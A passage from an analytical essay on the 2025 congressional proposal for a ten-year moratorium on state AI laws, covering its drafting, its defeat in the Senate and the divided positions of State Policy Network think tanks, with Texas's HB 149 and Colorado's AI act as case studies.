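# The State Policy Network and the 2025 Moratorium on State AI Laws

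## What the moratorium said and what the State Policy Network is

The State Policy Network (SPN) is an American nonprofit organisation that supports free-market think tanks working on state policy. Its full members are 64 think tanks across all fifty states, and it helps them win reforms in state capitals. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. The Senate struck this provision, the moratorium, by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, so it never became law.

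The proposal brought two of the network's commitments into conflict. On its website, the State Policy Network promises to advance both federalism and free enterprise. The two are usually compatible, since SPN tends to see Washington as the source of taxes and rules and the states as the place to cut them. With AI, those roles were reversed. American legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states, and Congress was now considering blocking such laws nationwide. A think tank that disliked the bills could support the proposal only by accepting that Washington should overrule its own state's legislature.

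Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Its plainest form is a statute in which Congress explicitly bars states from doing something. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide from the free-market R Street Institute, classifies the moratorium as "express preemption" of this kind.

The moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets budget measures pass the Senate by simple majority, while ordinary legislation usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill may contain. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must be more than incidental to the provision's policy aim. Any senator can object to a provision that fails this test, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. Much of what happened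 to the moratorium in June resulted from this rule.

### The House text

Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* proposed $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. It also proposed a moratorium. For ten years from enactment, no state or "political subdivision", such as a city or county, could enforce any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" three kinds of technology that had entered interstate commerce.

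The moratorium covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. An AI model is a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. The third definition is the broadest, covering any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". That wording would include statistical credit scores, which lenders were using long before chatbots became a concern.

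Because the moratorium would have barred only enforcement, states could still have passed AI laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, though few would have bothered to pass laws they could not enforce. The bar would also have applied to laws already passed.

It is hard to say how many statutes the moratorium would have voided, because that depends so much on the exceptions. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) sorted a sample of enacted state laws by how likely the moratorium was to void them. The likely ones included an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment and a Utah law that requires some businesses to disclose when consumers are dealing with generative AI. Texas's general privacy law was a possible one, since it lets residents opt out of automated profiling. California's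 rules for its own agencies' use of AI looked safe, because they do not regulate products in interstate commerce. Haykel works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied against the moratorium, and Frazier and Thierer would consider general privacy laws like Texas's safe. The Utah and Texas laws both had Republican lead sponsors, so the moratorium was not aimed only at Democratic states.

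The House text exempted any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. It also exempted a law that meets these conditions:

1. Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy it, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that adoption goes faster.
2. It puts no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax, for example) unless federal law imposes that requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions.
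3. It charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable systems.

The word "and" joins the second condition to the third, so a literal reading requires a law to satisfy all three. On that reading, an ordinary consumer-protection statute fails the first condition, because nobody wrote it to speed the adoption of AI.

Supporters read the text differently. Frazier and Thierer treat each condition as a separate exception, so a general ban on deceptive practices survives if it applies equally to AI and non-AI products. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, analysed the House committee's version and also concluded that technology-neutral laws would probably escape the moratorium, though it complained of "double-negative nested exceptions to exceptions". Weil (2025) disagreed in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly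 Violates the Byrd Rule*, arguing that neither the committee's text nor the one the House passed appeared to support the claim that generally applicable laws were exempt.

Under the literal reading, the words about generally applicable law add very little, which is one reason a court might have preferred the supporters' version. Courts can also rely on the traditional presumption against preemption when a statute is unclear. But a drafter who wanted three separate exceptions could have written "or", and companies facing a state lawsuit would have had good reason to point that out.

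Even under the generous reading, the moratorium could still have blocked a good deal of state law. Frazier and Thierer give the example of a state that amends its privacy law to require impact assessments only from companies that use AI models. The moratorium could block that amendment but would leave the general privacy law in force.

### From the House to the 99–1 vote

The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. In the Senate, the bill was subject to the Byrd rule, which Weil thought the moratorium clearly violated. In 2021 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, had judged the budget effects of a higher minimum wage "merely incidental", although a higher wage would plainly have changed federal spending. A ban on state AI laws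 had a much weaker link to the budget, and Weil found it implausible that the Commerce Department needed such a ban to buy new computer systems.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore replaced the outright prohibition with a condition on federal money, as The Texas Tribune explained. The money came from Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), a federal grant programme of about $42 billion for extending internet service. To receive the funds, a state could not enforce its AI laws for ten years. Haykel noticed that the first Senate text, of 5 June, also dropped the House's exception for criminal provisions. On 25 June the committee released a revision that called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and added $500 million in new BEAD money. According to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank opposed to the measure, these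 changes satisfied the parliamentarian.

This $500 million is a different sum from the House's, which was for federal computers. Cruz maintained that the AI condition applied only to the new money. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* reported his claim and a denial from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell argued that the condition could reach the old money too. The bill let the agency that runs BEAD "deobligate" grants, meaning withdraw a commitment to pay, even where it had already promised the money to a state. When the agency committed the same money again, the new conditions would attach to it. An addition worth 1.2% of the programme would thus give the federal government leverage over the whole programme.

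Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation read the text the same way in comments to Axios (2025). Alvarez (2025) agreed, writing in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that the full amount was probably at stake. All of them opposed the moratorium, and no court ever had to decide the question. But they describe a specific mechanism, and uncertainty alone would have put pressure on a state, because a governor could not have known in advance whether enforcing an AI law would cost the state a share of $500 million or its whole broadband grant. Texas had just adopted a broad AI law, HB 149, and the Tribune expected it to jeopardize even the smaller sum.

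By then, four Republican senators openly opposed the provision: Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson, Rand Paul and Tennessee's Marsha Blackburn. Cruz negotiated with Blackburn, and a compromise text appeared on 29 June. It cut the term to five years and listed certain laws as protected, including those on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. It kept the link to broadband money.

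A law on the list kept its exemption only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, applied this condition to Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists from imitation and which Blackburn particularly wanted to save. Nearly all of the act's burden falls on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate almost by design. They concluded that the compromise would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn had bargained for, and that companies could probably sue on their own to stop a state from enforcing its law.

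Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after striking it. She joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the provision, and the amendment passed 99–1 on the morning of 1 July. The Senate then approved the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. According to Inside Privacy, the House agreed on 3 July and President Trump signed the bill the next day.

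The 99–1 vote to strike the moratorium is a poor measure of the Senate's views on federal preemption. Cruz, the moratorium's own sponsor, voted to strike it after telling the chamber that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and blaming "outside interests" for its failure. He probably did so because the moratorium was likely to fail anyway. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus held together, the four Republican opponents brought the total to 51, enough to carry the amendment. Once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, a senator who liked the moratorium gained nothing by voting to keep it and would have had to explain that vote at home.

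Senators were also voting on one provision rather than on preemption in general. It was part of a budget bill, had broadband grants attached, and included no federal AI rules to replace what the states would lose. A senator could object to any of those features and still want Congress to override state AI laws by some other route. Alvarez, a critic of preemption, also attributed the defeat to the way Cruz and the House had built the measure for reconciliation, and warned against inferring that nearly every senator opposed the idea. It is unknown how many senators favoured preemption on 1 July. By Andrews's account, the compromise had momentum before Blackburn's reversal, which would make little sense if 99 senators had opposed it all along.

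### The State Policy Network

SPN grew out of the Madison Group, an informal circle of state think tanks and their supporters that first met in 1986 at the Madison Hotel in Washington. In 1992 it became an independent charity, with Thomas Roe, a South Carolina building-supplies businessman and Heritage Foundation trustee, as founding chairman. By SPN's count, 12 state-focused, free-market think tanks existed at the time. Tracie Sharp, who had helped build two of these think tanks, in Washington state and Oregon, has run SPN since 2000.

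SPN mostly does support work. It offers coaching for new chief executives, training in fundraising and communications, grants for policy campaigns, and working groups where think tanks share ideas that have succeeded in one state and might succeed in another. It also runs the Center for Practical Federalism, which teaches state and local officials how to guard their authority against federal overreach.

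Organisations join the State Policy Network by invitation, as either affiliates or partners. An affiliate is a state-based charity that works mostly on free-market or local solutions to state problems, has its own engaged board and can show stable and varied funding. The network states in its membership rules that it will probably reject applicants that get more than 10% of their budget from government, but elsewhere on its website it requires affiliates to take no government funding. Partners are a looser group of more than 100, including start-up think tanks that do not yet qualify as affiliates and national organisations that work on state issues. The network may invite them to working groups, grant programmes and the annual meeting, but they do not get all the benefits that affiliates do.

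SPN says that it "neither directs nor manages" its affiliates' programmes, and membership at either level gives an organisation no legal or financial stake in SPN. An affiliate that endorsed the moratorium or a partner that fought it was therefore speaking for itself.

The board ties SPN to the larger institutions of the American right. Its chairman, Lawson Bader, comes from DonorsTrust and Donors Capital Fund, which channel gifts from conservative and libertarian donors. Other directors come from the John William Pope Foundation, the Adolph Coors Foundation, the Bill of Rights Institute, the Heritage Foundation and Stand Together, the philanthropic organisation that Charles Koch founded. A director's employer is not necessarily a donor to SPN. In its public account of its funding, SPN says the money comes from individuals, charitable foundations and businesses. The account gives no names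 or amounts, apart from crediting Roe's own foundation with early support, so it does not show whether any of the businesses were technology companies.

SPN's central office left very little on record about the moratorium. A March 2026 copy of its policy page covers fiscal and regulatory policy, school education, and energy and the environment, but lists no AI programme. Its working groups deal with energy, fiscal and regulatory matters, and social welfare. The Center for Practical Federalism was the part of SPN most likely to object to the moratorium, but SPN's published description of the center discusses federal overreach in general terms and does not mention AI.

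Five of SPN's weekly reviews of the network's work, dated 30 May, 6, 13 and 27 June and 11 July 2025, contain no statement by SPN for or against the moratorium, but they do list other people's articles. The 6 June review included a *Denver Gazette* piece calling for a ten-year moratorium on new state AI regulation, by two writers from Colorado's Independence Institute and one from the Abundance Institute. The 27 June review included an article by Andy Fowler of Connecticut's Yankee Institute that made a similar case.

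Neither entry amounts to an endorsement, since the reviews list dozens of lawsuits, opinion pieces and budget studies, mostly in one line each. Both articles favoured the moratorium, and none of the five issues lists an article against it. That may be significant, but it is evidence about who was writing in June, and SPN's staff could have taken a position elsewhere. On 11 July, ten days after the vote, the State Policy Network (2025) listed a piece from Utah's Sutherland Institute on "Congress's Failed Moratorium" without comment.

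## The case for stopping state AI laws

Before the Senate vote, people at three state think tanks publicly supported a moratorium. Individual writers at Colorado's Independence Institute and Connecticut's Yankee Institute did so in the articles that the State Policy Network listed in June. Shayne Madsen and Vanessa Rutledge wrote the Colorado article for the *Denver Gazette* with Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a national group that promotes new technologies. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy endorsed the moratorium in its own name on 25 June, according to The Christian Post's *Nonpartisan group calls for moratorium on AI regulation in Virginia*.

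According to SPN's one-line summary, the Denver article called for ten years without *new* state AI regulations. Taken literally, that would have spared Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the House text would have made unenforceable. The summary is too short to show what the writers meant, but in August, after the vote, their institute's president, Jon Caldara (2025), called the moratorium "a smart move" and complained that Republicans had stripped it out. A fourth state group, Florida's James Madison Institute, also commented only after the vote. On 23 July, *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI* (Loesel, 2025) described the vote as a blow to the technology sector.

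National support was much broader. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has 41 entries. The free-market groups on it include Americans for Prosperity, Americans for Tax Reform, the Cato Institute, the American Enterprise Institute, the Club for Growth and the Abundance Institute. The list also includes Google, Meta, the venture-capital firm a16z and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Several landlords' associations are on it too, probably because the moratorium covered any automated score that influences a decision, and landlords use such scores to screen tenants.

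No state think tanks appear on the list. Their absence is weak evidence that they were reluctant to back the moratorium, since the list omits the Virginia Institute, which endorsed it, and the R Street Institute, where the idea began.

### From a learning period to a ten-year bar

On 17 May 2024, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the Colorado AI Act, the first comprehensive state AI statute. On 29 May, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period" in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He asked Congress to block new general-purpose AI regulators, new licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and to preempt state and local rules that got in the way of a national market. Existing law would have stayed in force, and states would have kept authority over some of their traditional fields, including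 education, insurance and law enforcement.

Thierer took the plan to Congress's Joint Economic Committee a week later. By the following April he was presenting it as a second choice. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) told a House working group that Congress would ideally preempt state barriers comprehensively, but that a pause would let it act even if it could not agree on what a federal framework should contain.

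Thierer's R Street proposal would have paused new rules from federal regulators as well as states. The House text, by contrast, bound only the states, covered existing laws, and made no exception for insurance or schools. Thierer still supported it. At a House hearing in May, he called a moratorium "a smart way" to give innovators breathing space, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

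### Interstate products and strict states

Supporters point out that AI products cross state lines. A company can train a model in one state, run it on servers in another and sell it in all fifty. The Cato Institute therefore considers AI an inherently federal matter, and warns that a state law on model development or computing power would affect products far outside that state.

This argument describes model development well, but most state AI laws deal with other things. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, 17 dealt with political advertising, and 16 set up bodies to study the technology. A Georgia rule on campaign advertisements in Georgia does not regulate how a California laboratory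 trains a model. Fu and Phillips-Robins, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found the case for federal rules strongest in model development, where companies sell much the same product everywhere. The moratorium covered both the development and the use of AI.

The second premise is that one strict state can set the rule for everyone. If a company cannot cheaply build a separate version for California, it will build its product to California's standard everywhere or withdraw it. Thierer (2025) argued in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that states stop being useful laboratories once this happens, because a state that wants lighter rules can no longer try them.

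Supporters of preemption often cited SB 1047, a 2024 California bill meant to reduce extreme risks from the most powerful AI models. It would have bound developers well beyond California, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The veto left Colorado's AI law as the best candidate for an outlier. Fu and Phillips-Robins compare Colorado with Vermont, which passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Congress overrode Vermont's law less than a month after it took effect, while about half the states had similar proposals pending. Colorado's law had no comparable support in other states in 2025. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill in March, and Texas scaled back its own version before passing it.

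So the danger was real in principle but had not yet materialized. The Vermont case also suggests that Congress can act quickly when it does, without first barring every state from acting.

The premise that California sets the standard for the whole country is in some tension with the complaint about a patchwork. If everyone builds to California's standard, companies face one rule rather than fifty, and their objection is to its content. Both problems can exist at once for different kinds of law, but a supporter who relies on both should say which laws cause which problem.

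### What a thousand bills amount to

The evidence for a patchwork was usually a count of bills. Thierer reported more than 900 by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024, and the total passed 1,000 by May. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), an analysis for the Consumer Federation of America, found that by 11 August governors had signed 219, or 21%, of the 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. Many AI bills create a task force or provide money and regulate nobody. A tracker limited to bills that apply generally to private companies contained 56, of which six had passed.

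The number of burdensome new laws is between six and 219, much closer to six than to 1,000. The count of 219 includes laws that cost companies nothing, while the count of six leaves out laws for a single sector, such as hiring or health care, which can be expensive for the companies they cover.

Winters and Weiland also found that 62% of the signed bills came from states that Trump won in 2024, and that California ranked only twelfth. These figures are reasonable evidence against the view that AI legislation is mainly Democratic, but a weaker response to Thierer's worry about the size of California's market. One California statute on AI models could matter more to a developer than a dozen laws in Montana, and Winters and Weiland stopped counting before California's legislature had finished its session.

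Still, companies have to spend some money tracking bills and lobbying on them before they pass. The count of 1,000 bills shows intense interest among legislators, but not that companies were already facing contradictory requirements. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in September 2025 that the feared conflict had not occurred.

### Small firms and China

Compliance has fixed costs, because a company of any size needs someone to read the statute, prepare the documents and keep the records. Each additional state law is therefore a greater burden on a small business than on a large one. Ament and Davia (2025) made this argument in *AI policy is too important for Colorado to get wrong*, on behalf of Colorado business groups, the day before the Senate vote. Youngkin had also made it when he vetoed Virginia's bill.

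The reasoning is sound, although none of these supporters measured the cost for an actual company. It also supports exempting small companies or agreeing on common definitions, which states could do themselves. Thierer's 2024 proposal suggested compacts between states if a national framework proved untenable. A moratorium would also protect Google and Meta as much as a ten-person start-up.

Another argument against state AI laws is competition with China. Thierer (2024) told Congress in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* that if fear-based policies hold back American AI, "then China wins". Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* warned that overregulation by some states would destroy American companies' ability to compete. The Virginia Institute's policy director, Caleb Taylor, pointed to the Chinese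 model DeepSeek R1.

Competition with China justifies the moratorium only if state laws substantially slow the companies that compete with China. A law like SB 1047 might have done so, but a ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements would not. The argument also depends on how strict the rules are, not on which government makes them. One burdensome federal law could slow American AI companies more than several mild state laws, and Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame the federal regulators of nuclear power and medicines for slowing those industries.

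### Congress's power and the use of a pause

Supporters also argued that Congress has both the power and the duty to act. The power comes from the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. Farlow, in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, considers it clear that this covers a moratorium on state AI laws. But Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field; it must also create a federal scheme that regulates private actors. The House text contained no rules for AI companies, so a state could have challenged it on this ground.

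A duty to act is harder to find in the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress a power and lets it decide when to use it. Courts can already strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. Thierer acknowledged this but did not want Congress to wait for the courts. He had a practical point, since lawsuits are slow and each deals with one law.

Supporters most often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as precedent. It barred states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce". Frazier and Thierer rightly use it to show that Congress can restrain the states without replacing state rules with a federal regime. The act's logic is similar to that of the moratorium's exception for generally applicable law, since both measures target rules that single out a new technology.

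But the act is a poor guide to what happens when states lose regulatory power. A state that cannot tax internet access can raise the money some other way. If it cannot enforce its rules on hiring algorithms, it must rely on general discrimination law, which may not cover the harm. The House moratorium would also have affected much more state law than a ban on certain taxes. The airline law of 1978, another of Frazier and Thierer's examples, is a closer match in one respect, because it stopped states from regulating fares and routes while Congress was removing federal controls. But a federal agency continued to regulate airline safety.

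The last premise is that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules. Polis's office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that he supported preempting state law for several years while Congress worked out a national solution, according to its *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*. But Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned of "the worst of both worlds", in which states could not act and there was no national policy, in an article quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

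History mostly supports Amodei here. California limited car emissions in the early 1960s, but the industry asked for national standards only a few years later, when New York and Pennsylvania were considering their own rules. Congress then legislated in 1965 and 1967. Fu and Phillips-Robins found a similar sequence with food labels. Companies come to accept a federal law when they fear a growing number of state laws more, and a moratorium removes that fear.

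Thierer's own precedents were also long-lasting. Congress made the internet tax ban permanent in 2016. A 2004 law that held back federal rules on commercial human spaceflight was, by his account, due to expire in 2028. Both pauses protected a young industry, as intended, but neither was a short wait before Congress wrote comprehensive rules.

Leaving states free to regulate AI has not produced a federal law quickly either. Andy Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026, described Congress as still gridlocked a year after the vote, despite several new drafts. Still, a ten-year pause would probably have made legislation less likely. It would have lasted through five Congresses, and for most of that time the most influential companies would have had little reason to want a bill. A pause of two or three years might have worked differently, because its expiry would have given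 them a deadline.

### A hiring tool in three states

Suppose a company with ten employees sells software that ranks job applicants, and its customers are private employers in Colorado, Texas and Virginia. The table compares the laws those states had enacted by the end of June 2025 with what would have remained under the House text. Federal discrimination law applies in all three states either way.

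| State | Without the moratorium | With the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | The 2024 act requires documentation, assessments for bias, notices and explanations to applicants, and reasonable care to prevent discrimination | The state cannot enforce the act; general discrimination law probably still applies |
| Texas | HB 149 confirms that discrimination law covers AI and bans intentional use of AI to violate constitutional rights | The state probably cannot enforce the AI-specific ban; general discrimination law probably still applies |
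| Virginia | No comparable AI law after the March 2025 veto; general discrimination law applies | General discrimination law probably still applies |

It is disputed whether the House text exempted generally applicable laws. Colorado's AI law placed some duties on the company that developed a tool and others on the employers that used it. Fines could reach $20,000 per violation (Paul and Dolven, 2025, *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law*).

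The moratorium would have been valuable to this company, but almost entirely because it would have blocked Colorado's law. Texas and Virginia require little, and none of it conflicts with Colorado's requirements. The result depends on the states chosen. If the company sold in Illinois instead of Virginia, it would have to comply with a second state law on AI in employment, and the patchwork would look more like the one supporters described.

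Colorado then changed its law without action by Congress. In August 2025 legislators postponed the act's effective date to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case against the state, and a federal court stopped enforcement. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, so the 2024 act would never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

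The new law's main duties begin on 1 January 2027, although another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), noted in May that xAI's challenge could delay them. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the hiring company must give employers technical documentation on the tool's intended uses, training data and limitations, tell them about material changes, and keep records for three years. Employers must tell applicants that they use the tool. A rejected applicant can expect a plain explanation within 30 days and may ask for a human to reconsider. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must allow 60 days to fix it before suing.

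Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the law voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of such technology. This may particularly help small vendors, because a large employer cannot use its bargaining power to make them pay for the employer's discrimination.

Both sides can cite this history. Colorado replaced an unpopular law with a lighter one by large majorities, which is how state experiments are supposed to work. But the change took two years, and a company that prepared for the 2024 act spent money on a law that never applied. The correction also wasn't purely local. The court order came before the repeal, and Westword reported that Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on lobbying.

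### Why make an exception for AI

The Virginia Institute for Public Policy's *VIPP Champions AI Moratorium, Invokes Commerce Clause* acknowledged that the institute values state governance on most issues, but argued that AI is different because it crosses state borders and affects national security and global markets. Taylor compared AI to the early internet, which he thought might never have become so important if states had regulated it the way they were trying to regulate AI.

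These criteria don't apply only to AI. Banking, energy and farming also cross state borders and affect global markets, so a group that applied the test consistently would have to give the federal government control of much of state economic policy. Thierer's point about strict states could narrow the exception. He argues that federalism protects a state's right to choose light regulation, and that California can take that choice away from Virginia. On this view, Congress defends the states when it stops one of them from governing the others. The argument is serious, but it covers only laws with large effects outside the state that passed them, and the moratorium made no such distinction.

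Even some supporters of markets were slow to accept preemption. In *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, a Reminder*, a writer for the American Enterprise Institute called himself "ordinarily a stout defender" of decentralised government and admitted he had started in the "mushy middle" on the question.

Local politics probably mattered as well. In Colorado, the Independence Institute faced a law its state had already passed, and federal preemption would have been faster than persuading a Democratic legislature to repeal it. Virginia had no such law because Youngkin had vetoed the bill. The moratorium would have shielded companies there from other states' rules and kept a later governor from enforcing a similar law.

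## The conservative case for state authority

Unlike Colorado or Virginia, Texas had a Republican legislature that was close to passing an AI law, HB 149, in late May 2025. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a free-market think tank in Austin, supported the bill, and the moratorium would have stopped Texas from enforcing much of it. State Policy Network's *Organization Directory* of November 2024 lists the foundation as an affiliate, so this objection to the moratorium came from a full member of the network.

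The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *State AI Policy Preemption*, a May 2025 memo, says more about California's faults than about states' rights. It condemns SB 1047 for its loose definitions and for requiring assurances that no developer could give, such as that a model has zero possibility of hazardous capabilities. The foundation then objects that the moratorium "as currently written" would preempt Texas as well. It asks for "a more tailored approach" that would still stop rules like California's but spare states trying to follow the Trump administration's AI policy.

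The foundation was asking for an amendment. It was content for Congress to overrule California, and it defended Texas's law because it thought the law was good. A statute could hardly exempt states for agreeing with the president, since a new one would take office during the ten years. But the memo also draws a distinction that Congress could write into law, between punishing people for building AI with a harmful purpose, as Texas's bill did, and requiring precautions before anyone has done harm, as SB 1047 did.

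The foundation also welcomed the companies that California's rules might drive to Texas. If Congress had blocked those rules, the companies would have had less reason to move.

### HB 149 under the House text

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* mainly bans intentional misuse of AI. Only the attorney general can sue under it, and a company that fixes a violation within 60 days of notice pays no fine. Otherwise the fine is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation a court considers fixable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers unfixable. The table compares the bill's main provisions with the House version of the moratorium.

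| Provision of HB 149 | Likely result under the House text |
|---|---|
| Nobody may build or deploy AI that intentionally encourages suicide, violence or crime | Texas could not enforce it |
| Nobody may build or deploy AI with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights, or with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Texas could not enforce it, but general discrimination law would probably still apply |
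| Nobody may build AI with the sole intent of producing child pornography or illegal sexual deepfakes | Texas could not collect the civil fines, but could still prosecute under the criminal laws that the provision cites |
| Nobody may intentionally build a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while posing as a child | Texas could not enforce it |
| Health-care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment | Texas probably could not enforce it |
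| State agencies must tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, and may not give people social scores | Probably survives, as a rule about the government's own conduct |
| Companies may test AI in a supervised "sandbox" without the usual licences | Survives |
| State law overrides city and county rules on AI | Survives |

The House text would have blocked HB 149's bans because they single out AI and carry civil penalties. It exempted provisions with criminal penalties and, at least on its supporters' reading, generally applicable laws. The chatbot provision would most clearly have been blocked, since it covers text conversations and, unlike the deepfake provision beside it, does not rest on an existing crime.

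The moratorium would have barred states only from enforcing laws that limit or regulate AI, so the sandbox, which loosens rules, would have survived. The override of local rules would have survived for the same reason. With that override, Texas was limiting its cities' authority roughly as Congress proposed to limit the state's, although the legislature replaced the local rules with state ones.

The foundation was right that the moratorium would have preempted Texas law. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, went further and told the IAPP that "there's really no version of this bill that could survive it". He overstated the effect on the sandbox and the rules on state agencies, but he was right about nearly everything that binds private companies. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who sponsored HB 149 in the Texas House, opposed the moratorium as too vague and too prescriptive, and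 expected it to produce "thousands of court cases".

Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on 22 June, after the Senate had tied the moratorium to broadband grants. He wrote in his signing message that it was unclear what the final federal law would contain, and that if Congress barred enforcement, he would tell state agencies to do whatever was necessary to protect federal funding (Office of the Texas Governor, 2025). The threat to the grants was therefore already influencing the governor of a large Republican state before Congress had passed anything.

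It is harder to tell whether the moratorium would have blocked Tennessee's law on voice cloning, the ELVIS Act of 2024. A rule against using a singer's voice without consent could count as generally applicable if it treated human impersonators and computer programs alike, but a rule against AI cloning tools could not. The House text would have preserved any part of the act that carries a criminal penalty, but the first Senate text dropped that exception. It is also unclear whether a singer's own lawsuit would count as enforcement by a state. The House text includes "civil liability" among the requirements that a state may not place on AI alone, which suggests that its drafters wanted to stop such suits.

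### Free-market critics of the Texas law

Free-market groups were already arguing about AI regulation in Texas before the 2025 session. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* reports that Capriglione modelled his first draft, later filed as HB 1709, on the European Union's AI Act, and that the draft covered AI in health care, employment and finance. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, a letter to Texas lawmakers, called the draft a "restrictive, blue-state model". The signatories expected compliance costs to fall hardest on small firms and open-source projects, and they recommended Utah's lighter law instead.

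People from eight SPN affiliates signed the letter: the Beacon Center of Tennessee, the Freedom Foundation of Minnesota, Montana's Frontier Institute, Florida's James Madison Institute, Utah's Libertas Institute, Idaho's Mountain States Policy Center, the Oklahoma Council of Public Affairs and Louisiana's Pelican Institute. None of the eight is in Texas, and the Texas Public Policy Foundation did not sign. Because the letter asked a state legislature to reject a bill, signing it was compatible with any view of federal preemption.

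The critics got much of what they wanted. HB 1709 never reached a House committee, and Capriglione returned with the narrower HB 149. David Dunmoyer, who ran the foundation's technology campaign, testified for the new bill, praising it for seeking "an environment of compliance rather than punishment". The state legislature had responded to complaints about a heavy bill by writing a lighter one, without help from Congress.

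Texas Policy Research is separate from the foundation and is not listed in SPN's 2024 directory. Its *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption* recounts that the group had recommended opposing HB 149 unless legislators added strict limits, an expiry date and an exemption for small businesses. In November 2025, sixteen Texas state senators from both parties urged the state's US senators, Ted Cruz and John Cornyn, to oppose any new federal moratorium. Texas Policy Research replied with *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws*, which used HB 149 as its main example of what goes wrong when states regulate AI.

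Its best evidence is that HB 149 requires 20 new state employees and costs about $25 million over its first two years, then about $10 million a year. A think tank that wants small government has good reason to object. But part of the money pays for the sandbox, which a pause on enforcement would not have closed.

Texas Policy Research also overstated its case when it complained of "heavy documentation requirements". The chapter of HB 149 that contains the bans creates no standing duty to file assessments or reports. It lets the attorney general request mostly high-level information about a system after a consumer has complained. A careful company would keep some records in case of such a request, but Colorado's 2024 act required much more documentation.

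The two Texas groups thus disagreed first about the law itself and then about who should make it. The foundation considered HB 149 a model for other states and wanted Congress to leave it alone, while Texas Policy Research thought it was a burden and welcomed federal help in stopping it.

### Authority by constitutional design

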